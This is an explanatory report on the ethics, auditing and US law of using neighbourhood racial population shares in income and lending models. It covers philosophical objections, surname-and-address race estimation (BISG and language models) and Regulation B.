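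A general ban on judging people by group would forbid some judgments that aren't wrong. Beeghly imagines a lost five-year-old who sees a stranger in an official-looking uniform and expects help. The child has judged a person by apparent group membership and has done nothing wrong. Lenders also generalize when they count a degree in someone's favour, because a degree predicts income only if other graduates have earned more. *Differences That Make a Difference* argues that statistical profiling is a universal feature of human thought. If so, the right to be treated as an individual can't be a right never to be generalized about.

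Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower requirement. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, discuss Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's proposal that decision-makers must use all the relevant information reasonably available to them, statistical or not. Under this proposal, a lender would be wrong to rely on tract averages when it could ask for payslips. But the proposal doesn't support excluding race, because leaving out a racial share that adds relevant information would also be a failure to treat people as individuals.

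Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, instead bases the requirement on respect for autonomy, which allows generalizations as long as the decision-maker recognizes people's capacity to shape their own lives. Munch and Knudsen object that wrongfully locking someone up, for example, can violate their autonomy without ignoring their individuality. They would require evidence about people as agents, meaning their intentions, beliefs and desires. A tract's racial share fits both accounts poorly, because the only choice by the applicant that it could reflect is where to live, and many people have little choice about that.

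A tract's average rent is hardly better evidence of one resident's income than its racial share. The complaint is about thin evidence, and the white resident of the mostly Black tract can make it as forcefully as a Black neighbour with the same income. It supports collecting payslips more than it supports deleting race while keeping other neighbourhood averages. It also has less force where no adequate record could exist. A car insurer can't observe next year's accidents, so it has to generalize, and the dispute is then about which generalizations are acceptable.

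### Marking a group as inferior

Some generalizations seem worse than others because of what they express. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her view, an act can demean someone if it uses a trait with a history of mistreatment and the person acting has power over the other. Firing a woman for being a woman meets both conditions, but firing her for the number of syllables in her surname meets only the second, because that trait has no history of mistreatment.

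A negative weight on the Black population share in a lending model plausibly meets both conditions too. The lender has power over applicants, and American lenders have a history of rating neighbourhoods lower because Black people lived there. On Hellman's view, it doesn't matter whether the lender dislikes Black people or whether an applicant later finds a cheaper loan elsewhere.

One objection is that the weight can't send applicants a message because they never see it. Defenders can answer that an act's meaning depends on its social context, so it can have that meaning even if nobody hears the message. A harder objection is that breaking a convention of respect may not matter in itself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tourist who uses a word without knowing it is a slur. If the word harms nobody and the tourist isn't to blame for not knowing, it's unclear what is wrong with saying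 it, which suggests that the wrong lies in the harm or the speaker's attitude. But a modeller who puts a column labelled "percent Black" into a lending model differs from the tourist, because the history of redlining is well known.

With population shares, the people who lose loans are not always the people whom the weight demeans. A white resident of a mostly Black tract may lose a loan, but the weight doesn't mark white people as inferior. A Black resident of a mostly white tract who gets a high prediction and a loan could still reasonably object that the model treats Black neighbours as a reason to predict a lower income.

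The argument supports deleting the share, but it is a much weaker reason to delete rent or education, which don't have the same social meaning. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a substitute chosen because it tracks race. The encyclopedia describes a proposal to treat perfect proxies as a separate category, neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The radio audience from the fourth section would belong in that category because it tracks the racial share exactly. A lender who added it to get around a ban on racial shares would express much the same attitude as one who used the shares.

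### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman's second argument also applies to neutral inputs. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) describes Darnell, whom employers pass over because of his Black-sounding name. He therefore earns less than he should, and a lender refuses him a mortgage because of his low income. The lender didn't cause the discrimination, but it makes the effects worse by basing its decision on them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and argues that everyone has a moral reason to avoid it.

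Accurate data do not by themselves justify a lending decision. In Hellman's example, Darnell really does earn less, but discrimination has lowered his income. Replacing income with credit history, health and marital status does not necessarily help, because discrimination may have damaged all of those too.

The principle gives the lender a reason to approve Darnell, but other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman accepts that the principle may change decisions only for people just below the cut-off. In another example, a life insurer wants to charge a woman more because an abusive partner has put her life at risk. Hellman thinks the principle should prevail here, and the insurer should spread the cost across all its customers. An insurer that did this alone could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so a law may be necessary.

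Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong, because the decisions in Hellman's examples also harm people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. That harm is a reason against the decisions whether the people's troubles began with injustice or bad luck. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, similarly argues that some of the appeal of the principle against compounding injustice comes from a different duty, that of proportionality.

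Some of the examples also involve exploiting an injustice, which can express acceptance of it. To separate exploiting an injustice from compounding one, Eidelson imagines a state that refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test indicates a tendency to violence. The prisoner was abused as a child, which made the test result worse. The state would want to know about violent tendencies even in a world without child abuse, so it isn't exploiting the abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong here, and thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, responsible and dangerous. Hellman has replied that their intuitions may simply differ.

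This disagreement matters less for racial shares than for most inputs. Schooling would probably help predict income even in a just society, so a lender who uses it isn't necessarily exploiting injustice. Racial shares would probably predict much less without past or present discrimination, so using them to refuse loans looks like exploiting injustice. Eidelson allows that Hellman's account may still hold when a decision-maker uses an unjust pattern directly.

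The argument applies to some residents better than others. Eidelson describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice but loses an opportunity because of a generalization about Black candidates. The decision doesn't compound an earlier wrong, yet it seems objectionable for the same reason. A fairly paid white resident of a mostly Black tract is in a similar position. Both can complain that the lender is profiting from an injustice, even though they weren't its victims.

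### What people can't change

Whether people can control a trait is a poor test of whether it is fair to use it, though it may also seem unfair to penalize people for their race or their neighbours' race because they can't control either. The encyclopedia points out that people can change their religion or marital status, yet refusing to hire someone because of either can still be discrimination. And some uses of unchangeable traits seem fair, such as a minimum height for firefighters if the job requires it.

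Moreau's *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* gives a better account of what is at stake. On this account, people should be able to decide where to live and whom to associate with without always having to treat a trait such as race as a disadvantage, though others' interests can limit this freedom. This explains why religion is on the list of protected traits even though people can change their religion.

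Population shares fit this account well because people can move. Suppose a lender predicts every resident's income from the toy city's line, 80 − 30*s*. A family from group B that moves from the second tract to the first raises its own predicted income by $24,000 without earning more. If each tract has 4,000 residents and the family of four replaces a group A family of the same size, group B's share in the first tract rises by a tenth of a percentage point, which lowers everyone's predicted income there by $30. If 100 such families arrive, everyone's predicted income there falls by $3,000.

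The lender has therefore given residents of the first tract a financial reason to keep B families out, and A families a reason not to move to the second. The white resident's complaint is stronger here than under Hellman's arguments, because the model makes it more expensive to live among Black people. It is still weaker than a Black neighbour's, because the white resident can escape the cost by moving, while a Black family may face other racial disadvantages wherever it goes. Some of Moreau's critics conclude from this that the underlying wrong is the subordination of a group rather than the loss of freedom.

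### Making racial categories more rigid

Using race in official decisions can also make racial categories seem more natural than they are. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* illustrates this with the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant. In 1920 an Oregon court ruled that he could become a citizen, which at the time required being white or of African origin. The government appealed, and the appeal court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" was white. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not. Caste, religion and birthplace had helped to decide his race, although people now tend to think of them as mere proxies for race.

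Modellers who decide which inputs are "racial" make similar judgements, usually with less scrutiny than a court. They may also create new groups whose members are treated worse. A lender who sorts tracts by their Black share makes "mostly Black area" a category with financial consequences for everyone who lives there, including white residents.

This is the weakest of the five arguments for exclusion, though. Someone who wants to remove proxies still has to decide what counts as racial, so exclusion has the same problem. Deleting a column also leaves the inequality in place, and Eidelson argues that the inequality itself sustains racial stereotypes. If most people in the poorest tracts are Black, residents and lenders will notice whether or not a model includes racial shares. The concern better supports choosing categories carefully and not treating them as facts of nature.

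### Is the wrong to a person, a group or a place?

A resident of B who earns 90 and can't get a loan has a personal complaint. The argument that using racial shares is demeaning also applies to members of the group who were never refused anything. It's harder to say that the lender wrongs the tract, because a tract has no interests apart from those of the people in it.

Place still matters, because people's losses also affect their neighbours. If a lender refuses everyone in the second tract, local shops lose customers and young people know fewer adults who can help them find work. Eidelson argues that concentrated disadvantage does much more damage than the same individual losses would if they were spread out.

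Group averages can hide who bears these losses. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects that justice concerns individuals, and that a focus on averages ignores how benefits and burdens are distributed within a group. For example, a lender could raise B's approval rate by approving more B residents in the first tract, without making any loans in the second. Eidelson also thinks that individuals are what ultimately matter, and that groups are important because membership affects their members' lives.

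### When ignoring race does harm

Eidelson's own argument concerns future harm. Inequality that follows racial lines does extra damage because it isolates people and feeds self-confirming stereotypes. Selecting people accurately on merit tends to reproduce that pattern, since disadvantaged people have had fewer chances to acquire merit. This would be a problem even if a decision-maker knew exactly how everyone would perform, and even if the pattern had arisen innocently.

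On this view, whether to exclude race depends on what exclusion does to the pattern. In the four-tract city, one mostly-B tract gained its loans but lost its grants when the share was dropped. The same principle therefore counts in favour of exclusion for the lender and against it for the council. It also makes the answer depend on consequences that are hard to predict. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its criteria to approve more Black applicants. If many of them default and lose their homes, the change could worsen racial inequality.

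A critic who favours colour-blind policy would reply that using race is wrong whether it helps or harms a disadvantaged group. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects that this treats an attempt to repair racial inequality like an act of racial hostility. The arguments above mostly support distinguishing the two, since sending grants to a poor B tract neither compounds an injustice nor uses one against its victims.

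A poor family from group A that misses out on aid because its tract has too few group B residents can object that nobody looked at its circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether this is discrimination. Some think discrimination can be based on any socially important trait, while others think it can be based only on traits that define disadvantaged groups. The family is equally poor either way, so the case for using race to allocate aid is much weaker if officials can measure need directly.

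### Research, aid and decisions about individuals

The objections therefore apply unevenly to the three main uses of racial shares.

| Objection | Describing inequality | Allocating aid | Refusing or pricing a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people's own records | Doesn't apply | Applies to households more than areas | Strong if better records are available |
| Marks a group as inferior | Depends on presentation | Possible, if aid carries a stigma | Strong |
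| Compounds injustice | Doesn't apply | Often favours using race | Strong |
| Puts a price on race or neighbours | Doesn't apply | Usually weak | Strong |
| Makes categories more rigid | Some force | Some force | Some force |

A researcher who regresses tract income on racial shares to describe segregation doesn't refuse anyone anything. Leaving the shares out would hide the pattern the research is about. The main risk is that readers will take a reported weight as a fact about what Black people earn or can achieve. A lender could also reuse published predictions, and the objections in the last column would then apply.

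With aid, it matters whether the recipient is an area or a household. A council choosing where to open a job centre has to compare places, so facts about places are the right kind of evidence, and an area's racial share may indicate disadvantage that isn't apparent from rents. An official choosing between two households can usually find out more about each. In that case, using race is easiest to defend if there's good reason to think the other indicators miss a group's poverty.

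A lender who can ask for payslips has little reason to use racial shares despite the objections, because the shares add almost no accuracy once actual income is known. A lender who can't get payslips gains more accuracy from the shares, but also refuses more people because of who their neighbours are. Decisions about individuals can also use race in an applicant's favour, as in the simulated college admissions from the previous section. Most of the objections are then weaker for the applicants who benefit, but those who narrowly miss out can still ask why their own records weren't enough. Population shares would serve this purpose poorly, because a college that favoured applicants from mostly Black tracts would also help white applicants who live there, and would not help Black applicants from mostly white suburbs.

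## How is a model audited for racial disparity?

A lender that leaves race out of its income model can't tell from its own records whether the model underestimates Black applicants' incomes, because the records don't include applicants' race. To audit the model, somebody has to recover that information.

An auditor starts by obtaining or estimating each applicant's race and storing it where the model can't use it. The auditor then compares predictions and errors between groups, traces any gap to particular inputs, and looks for another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap.

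The most direct way to learn people's race is to ask them. American mortgage lenders must ask, but other American lenders generally may not. Some people decline to answer when asked, and the audit's results can be misleading if their incomes differ from those of the people who answer.

Race can influence a model even if the auditor keeps the race data in a separate file. A modeller who keeps adjusting the weights until the audit shows no gap has used race to choose the weights, much like the methods Lipton and colleagues criticized.

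### Estimating race from a name and an address

When nobody has recorded race, American auditors usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method uses neighbourhood population shares to predict race instead of income. Each group gets a score:

score = group's share of people with the surname × group's share of the tract ÷ group's share of the country

The estimated probability that someone belongs to a group is that group's score divided by the sum of all the scores. Dividing by the group's national share keeps the formula from counting the group's overall size twice.

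This example uses the two Alabama tracts from the first section and an invented surname whose bearers are 60% white and 30% Black. The national shares are 2020 census figures from *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026).

| | White | Black | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the surname | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Country | 57.8% | 12.1% | 30.1% |
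| First tract | 86.3% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Second tract | 41.6% | 54.5% | 3.9% |
| **Estimate for someone in the first tract** | **85%** | **12%** | **3%** |
| **Estimate for someone in the second tract** | **24%** | **75%** | **1%** |

In the second tract, the score for Black is 30 × 54.5 ÷ 12.1 = 135.1. The scores for white and everyone else are 43.2 and 1.3, so the probability of being Black is 135.1 ÷ 179.6, or 75%. If a Black family with this surname moves to the first tract, where the median income is about $26,500 higher, an auditor will probably count the family as white.

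BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, which isn't quite true. Relatives with the same surname often live near each other, and Korean and Vietnamese Americans, whom BISG groups together as Asian, tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

The method also depends on a census list of surnames. The latest list, published in April 2026, has 156,620 names but omits the surnames of about 10% of the population, because it includes only names that occur at least 100 times. For people with unlisted surnames, BISG uses the racial composition of their tract. In the voter files of North Carolina and Florida, this affects 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6–11% of white voters.

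Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. They ran it on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Assigning each voter their most likely race was correct for 81% of voters overall, but for 91% of white voters and only 65% of Black voters. Almost a third of Black voters were labelled as white.

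BISG's accuracy also varies by state. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) found that BISG tended to underestimate the Black share of tracts in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina but overestimated it in California. Adjusting California's results for the error seen in the other three states would make them less accurate.

### Likeliest race or weighted probabilities

BISG gives the probability that a person belongs to each racial group, and an auditor has to decide how to use these probabilities to estimate the gap between groups. One option is to assign each person their most likely race. Another is to weight people by their probabilities when calculating group averages, so that someone with a 75% probability of being Black has a weight of 0.75 in the average for Black people.

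*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why the results differ. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 70% − 30% = 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority will report a gap of 100 points, because this method counts the 30 B residents who got loans as A and the 30 A residents who were refused as B.

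Weighting by probability gives the correct gap of 40 points here, but only because neighbours are treated alike. If A residents do better than B residents with the same surname and address, weighting understates the gap because it assigns both the same race probabilities.

A test on real mortgage applications used only location to infer race. The first method generally overstated the racial gap, and the second tended to understate it. The first method's error also depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning a race.

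In the two-tract toy city, an auditor with only addresses would estimate a 90% probability of A in the first tract and 90% of B in the second. In version one, the audit gives these results, in thousands of dollars:

| Gap, A minus B | True | Likeliest race | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted income | 19.2 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Actual income | 30 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Average error | −10.8 | 0 | 0 |

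Both methods fail to detect the error, because it averages zero within each tract and the auditor can't distinguish neighbours by race. Surnames would help if they differed enough between the groups. An audit based on estimated race is therefore better at finding gaps between neighbourhoods than unfairness within them.

### Errors that follow income

More data doesn't fix the mistakes in estimated race, because they are related to income. Argyle and Barber found in 2024 that BISG is most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white when they live in richer, better-educated and more politically active neighbourhoods.

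*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) repeated the test in North Carolina. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. The error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for every additional $10,000 in an area's median household income.

Misclassifying race more often in richer areas is a particular problem for an audit of income predictions. Suppose 100 Black residents of a poor area each earn 40 and 100 Black residents of a rich area each earn 80, so their average income is 60. If an auditor misclassifies the race of 40% of those in the poor area and 65% of those in the rich area, 60 lower earners and 35 higher earners remain, and their average income is about 55. Any comparison of the model's errors also leaves out most of the higher earners.

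Other mistakes can reduce the measured gap, such as counting prosperous white people as Black. A second paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, October 2026), measured the net effect. It compared the percentages of Black and white voters who lived in ZIP codes with above-median income, and the percentages who were registered Democrats. Each figure is the Black percentage minus the white percentage.

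| | True gap | BISG | Corrected BISG | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area, Florida | −28.6 | −12.4 | −40.0 | −24.1 |
| Richer area, North Carolina | −15.8 | −7.5 | −26.7 | −14.9 |
| Democrat, Florida | 53.1 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 38.9 |
| Democrat, North Carolina | 58.3 | 17.4 | 61.1 | 40.5 |

BISG estimated each gap at less than half its actual size. It probably underestimated the gap in neighbourhood income partly because it used only each voter's surname and county, which can't show whether Black voters tend to live in a county's poorer areas.

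The correction, called BIRDiE, worked fairly well for party registration but badly overshot for neighbourhood income. As applied here, it assumed that once a voter's race is known, neither name nor location helps predict the outcome. This is essentially the constancy assumption from the second section, that members of a group are the same on average wherever they live. It can't hold when the outcome is the income of the place where someone lives. A correction that has worked well for other outcomes may therefore be unreliable for auditing an income model.

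### Newer ways to estimate race

The language model in the table is Gemini 3.0 Flash. Dasanaike gave it each voter's full name and county and asked for a racial category. On a Florida sample with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, it was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for BISG when BISG also used first and middle names. The biggest improvements over BISG were for Black voters (82% against 67%) and Asian voters (73% against 60%).

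The January paper found no statistically significant link between the language model's mistakes and neighbourhood income for Black voters in North Carolina. The October paper, which covered four states, was less favourable. With the language model, the link was about half as strong as with BISG in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but no weaker in Florida. For Hispanic voters, the language model didn't reduce the link.

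More capable models are not reliably better at labelling people's race. GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning labelled 91% of a racially balanced sample as white. An auditor would have to test any model on people whose race is known before relying on its labels.

Dasanaike and Imai instead keep BISG and add estimates for surnames missing from its list. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar names close together, to estimate a rare surname's racial distribution from those of similar surnames. Their best version uses full names and was trained on the records of two million voters in four other southern states. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and in its Black share from 10.0 to 5.3. It also weakened the link between errors and tract income. But changing the estimates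 for unlisted surnames alone lowered the error in the Black share among all the state's voters only slightly, from 7.9 to 7.5 points.

### When estimated race goes into a regression

Besides comparing averages, auditors often regress a price or prediction on race and other characteristics, and treat the coefficient on race as the disparity that those characteristics don't explain. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when the regression uses estimated race.

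They matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. By reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. But only 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, and 11% of those labelled white were Black. If mislabelling only mixed the groups together, the average price for people labelled Black would be $2.08 above the true white average, and the average for people labelled white would be $0.37 above it, so the measured gap would fall to $1.71.

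The gap measured with estimated race was $3.42, twice that amount and well above the true figure. The difference arises because the method tends to assign people to the group that dominates their ZIP code, so its errors aren't random. It is more likely to label a white resident as Black in a mostly Black area, and if prices there are high, that resident's price raises the Black average. For Hispanic and Asian voters, using estimated race slightly understated the gap.

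Even after adjusting for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap was $2.27 with estimated race, compared with $1.74 with reported race. Xin and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat such results as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. The study used average prices for a standard driver, so it tests the auditing method but provides little information about what these voters paid.

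In 2013, US regulators relied on BISG in a case against the car-loan company Ally that cost it $98 million. Republican congressional staff later called the analysis "junk science". The evidence since then supports some of their concern about the size of estimated gaps, but it doesn't show that the gaps are imaginary, and BISG often understates them.

### Using population shares directly

An auditor can measure how outcomes vary with an area's racial composition without guessing anyone's race. This audit uses the population shares whether or not they are inputs to the model.

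*Impact Charts* (Vengroff, 2024) introduces a way to audit for racial disparity without assuming straight-line relationships. The method trains 50 models to predict an outcome for each area, each on a random 80% of the data. It then divides every prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the overall average. A chart plots each input's contribution against that input's value. The spread among the 50 models' results for an area shows how uncertain the estimate is.

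The analysis of DeKalb County, Georgia, predicted eviction filings per 100 renters from renters' median income and their racial and ethnic shares. The Black share contributed between about −15 and +15 filings to the prediction, compared with −5 to +5 for income. In all 50 models of home values around Los Angeles, the white share lowered the predicted value wherever fewer than about 24% of homeowners were white.

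These contributions have the same limits as a regression weight, so the contribution of the Black population share may include the influence of missing inputs such as renters' savings. When inputs are closely related, their contributions also depend on how the method divides credit among them.

An auditor of an income model could use each tract's prediction error as the outcome. In the four-tract city, the rent-only model's average errors differ by 8 between the mostly-A and mostly-B tracts. The difference is 16 when the auditor compares only the two new tracts, which have the same rent and therefore the same predicted income.

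*Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compares credit scores across ZIP codes by the white share of mortgage applicants, using records for about 500,000 consumers in North Carolina from March 2010. The average score was 648 in the tenth of ZIP codes with the lowest white share and 708 in the tenth with the highest. People in the ZIP codes with the lowest white share also had more late payments, so the 60-point difference alone doesn't show that the scoring formula is unfair.

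The method first predicts scores from credit records, which explained 75% of the variation. It then adds the ZIP code's racial shares to test whether they improve the prediction. If they do, the formula may partly reflect race. But the formula is secret and the regression only approximates it, so the association could also come from legitimate parts of the formula that the regression failed to reproduce.

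Sandy and colleagues also note that credit applicants may not resemble their neighbours. In the ZIP codes with the lowest white share of applicants, 43% of mortgage applicants were white, but only 28% of residents were. The researchers therefore measured racial shares among both applicants and residents. In a 1980 case against the oil company Amoco, a federal court in Georgia was not persuaded by a plot of credit-card acceptance rates against the non-white share of Atlanta ZIP codes.

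None of this solves the problem from the toy city, where the model's predictions were exactly right for each tract but wrong for both groups. The auditor needs data on individuals to solve it.

### What a gap between groups means

Even with perfect data on race, different error rates across groups don't necessarily mean that a model is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness when the data reflect real inequalities.

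For example, suppose half of graduates earn 110 and half earn 70, while half of non-graduates earn 45 and half earn 35. A model whose only input is whether someone has a degree predicts 90 for graduates and 40 for non-graduates. Its error is always 20 for graduates and 5 for non-graduates. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B have degrees, the average error size is 17 for A and 8 for B. The model is equally accurate for A and B graduates, and for A and B non-graduates. The gap arises because graduates' incomes are harder to predict and A has a larger share of graduates.

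Comparing people with the same qualifications would reveal this, but it also removes any disadvantage B faced in getting a degree. The auditor should therefore report the results with and without matching on qualifications and explain why they differ.

The auditor also can't measure errors for people the lender refused unless it sees their payslips. In the toy city, those people include most of B's high earners, so the audit would miss the most harmful errors. Reweighting the approved applicants to resemble everyone who applied helps only if approved and refused people with the same recorded characteristics have similar incomes. To check this, the lender would have to collect payslips from some of the people it refused.

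### Finding the cause and looking for a better model

In a linear model, an auditor can divide a gap in average predictions exactly between the inputs. Each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages for that input. For the four-tract model that used rent and a radio station's audience, 73 − 40*z* + *x*, the gap between mostly-A and mostly-B tracts divides as follows:

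| | Mostly-A average | Mostly-B average | Weight | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio audience (*z*) | 0.3 | 0.7 | −40 | 16 |
| Rent, in hundreds of dollars (*x*) | 14 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | | | **20** |

The auditor should examine the radio audience variable first, since it accounts for four-fifths of the gap and has no plausible effect on income. But if the modeller deletes it and refits the model, rent would pick up half of its contribution, and the gap would fall by only 8 instead of 16. The auditor therefore has to refit the model and measure the gap again after each change.

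The lender next searches for what American lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. It first decides how to measure accuracy and disparity, and how much accuracy it is willing to lose. It then trains many models with different inputs and settings, rejects those that are too inaccurate, and picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity.

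Sometimes the model with the smaller gap in approval rates is also more accurate. In the version of the toy city where only high earners have degrees, adding degrees to a model that uses tracts raises correct decisions from 74% to 100% and cuts the gap from 80 points to 60. More often, a smaller gap comes with lower accuracy. In the California comparison from the sixth section, the random forest's gap was 2.3 points smaller than the most accurate model's, but its accuracy was 2.9 points lower. Whether such a model serves the lender's purpose equally well is a business and legal judgement.

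A search through hundreds of models will find some with small racial gaps by chance. The auditor should therefore measure the selected model's gap again on people whose data were not used in the search.

Using estimated race can also lead an auditor to prefer the model with the larger gap. If the auditor of the toy city knows only addresses and weights by probability, the estimated gap for the model with degrees is 38 points instead of the true 60. The estimate for a model that uses only tracts is correct, so the auditor would prefer the model with degrees to a tract-only model with a gap of 50 points. This method favours models whose disparities are between neighbours, because an audit based on addresses can't measure them.

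### Privacy and the race file

A file that lists customers' race is dangerous if it leaks, and a lender could use it to discriminate. Customers may reasonably doubt a lender's promise that disclosing their race won't affect its decisions. A lender can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, but this doesn't respect privacy any better. Customers have to give the lender those details, so they lose the choice to keep their race private, and they may never learn that the lender has labelled them, perhaps wrongly.

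Language models add a further risk because an auditor may have to send names to an outside company. Open-weight models avoid this because they can run on the auditor's own computers. In Dasanaike's tests, the best open-weight models were roughly as accurate as the version of BISG that also uses first and middle names.

A trusted third party could hold the race data instead, an approach Xin and colleagues take from work for the British government. The lender would send its predictions to the third party, which would match them to people's race and return only the averages for each group, so the lender would never see anyone's race. The third party would not need to know how the model works.

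Averages can still expose people in small groups. If a tract has one Asian applicant, the Asian average is that person's predicted income. The intermediary would have to merge or withhold such results, which makes it harder to detect unfair treatment of the smallest groups. Public census figures carry much less risk, which is one of Vengroff's reasons for using them. A lender that has no race data could sensibly start by checking errors against neighbourhood racial and ethnic shares, then ask for individual data if the results look worrying or the model is likely to treat neighbours differently.

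### Audits that change nothing

An auditor can find a disparity without anybody acting on it, which was Citizens Advice's complaint about the British study of car insurance. A company can dispute what the result means, as COMPAS's defenders did. And if the auditor misses most of a gap because race was estimated, the company can present the audit as proof that its model is fair.

These outcomes are less likely if the company commits itself before anyone sees the results. It would have to name the criterion, the size of gap that requires action, how much accuracy it will give up and who can withdraw the model. Publishing those terms would let outsiders check whether the company kept to them.

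Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts requires annual tests and bans certain inputs regardless of the test results. The tests help borrowers only if Earnest acts on the results.

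## What does the law allow?

Earnest's promise to test its models binds only Earnest. Other American lenders must look to statutes and regulations to learn which inputs they may use and how they may respond if an audit finds a gap. The law is clearest about racial population shares, which lenders generally can't use to decide on loans, however much they improve accuracy.

### The race of an applicant's neighbours

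The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits creditors from discriminating against an applicant on the basis of race, but it doesn't specify whose race. Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the act. According to its official commentary, as currently published on Lexaris, an online collection of laws, the ban also covers the race of people the applicant associates with. For example, a lender may not discriminate because of "the race of other residents in the neighborhood" where the collateral is located.

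White and Black residents of a mostly Black tract therefore both have a legal complaint if a lender refuses them a mortgage because of the tract's Black share. The example mentions only property offered as security, so a credit-card company might argue that living near people isn't the same as associating with them. But under the commentary's rule for credit-scoring systems, which allows age, "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". The company would find it hard to persuade a court that a tract's Black share is unrelated to race.

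A lender who wants only accurate predictions, like the employers in Phelps's theory of statistical discrimination, can still break the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B for most lenders, treats disparate treatment as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate" (*§ 1002.4 General rules*).

Housing law has a similar rule for companies that buy home loans from lenders. A Fair Housing Act regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discrimination in the purchasing of loans* (2011), bars them from buying loans in some neighbourhoods but not others because of race. Lexaris' *24 CFR Part 100* still lists the regulation. According to the text in FindLaw's *Discrimination in the purchasing of loans*, last updated in January 2025, buyers may consider factors justified by business necessity, such as protection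 against default, provided that "no such factor may in any way relate to race".

The more plausible reading of those words is that a buyer can't defend an explicitly racial factor by calling it good business. A literal reading would rule out rent, education and almost everything else in an income model, since most facts about people are at least slightly correlated with race.

Congress went further for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies central to the American market for existing mortgages. U.S. Code's *Fair housing* requires the housing secretary to forbid them from discriminating by race when they buy mortgages. The ban includes considering a home's location, or the age of its neighbourhood or census tract, in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It could therefore apply to a model like the one in the fourth section, which replaced the racial share with a tract number and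 made the same predictions.

### Research, race data and advertising

These rules don't stop a researcher from regressing tract income on racial shares. ECOA governs how creditors treat applicants, and the Fair Housing Act governs housing and home loans. Teaching the Georgia course and publishing the Census Bureau's tables are not lending or housing transactions.

Lenders can study neighbourhoods too. The commentary suggests that a bank planning a credit programme for people who would otherwise be refused could compare mortgage data with demographic data for its area. The bank has a legal problem when the racial shares affect its decision on an application. Buying income estimates from a company that had used the shares would probably not solve this, because the shares would still affect the decision.

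Regulation B also limits when creditors can collect race data for audits. Outside mortgage lending, they may generally ask applicants about race only in special circumstances, such as to test their own compliance. They must then tell applicants that answering is optional and explain why they are asking.

Business lending will be another exception. A lender that makes at least 1,000 covered loans to small businesses in both 2026 and 2027 must start asking small-business applicants for the race of their main owners in January 2028. It must store the answers separately from the rest of the application, and staff who help decide on the loan generally may not see them. This is much like the separate race file described in the previous section.

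Lenders have more freedom in deciding whom to approach, because ECOA mainly protects applicants. If a lender uses predicted incomes to choose which tracts receive leaflets about a cheap loan, people in other tracts may never hear about it and so won't apply. Regulation B also bans statements that would discourage people from applying, but under its commentary since July 2026, encouraging one group can't count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. According to Good Morning America, critics argue that the new rules will make it easier to market loans to mostly white neighbourhoods and leave minority communities to high-cost lenders.

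### The effects test

Rent, tract numbers and college default rates don't include race, so a lender who uses them isn't openly treating people differently by race. For almost 50 years, applicants could still challenge such inputs under the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact.

The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. A power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful, even without proof that the company meant to discriminate, because they had not been shown to relate to doing the jobs well. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, adopted the same approach for credit in 1977.

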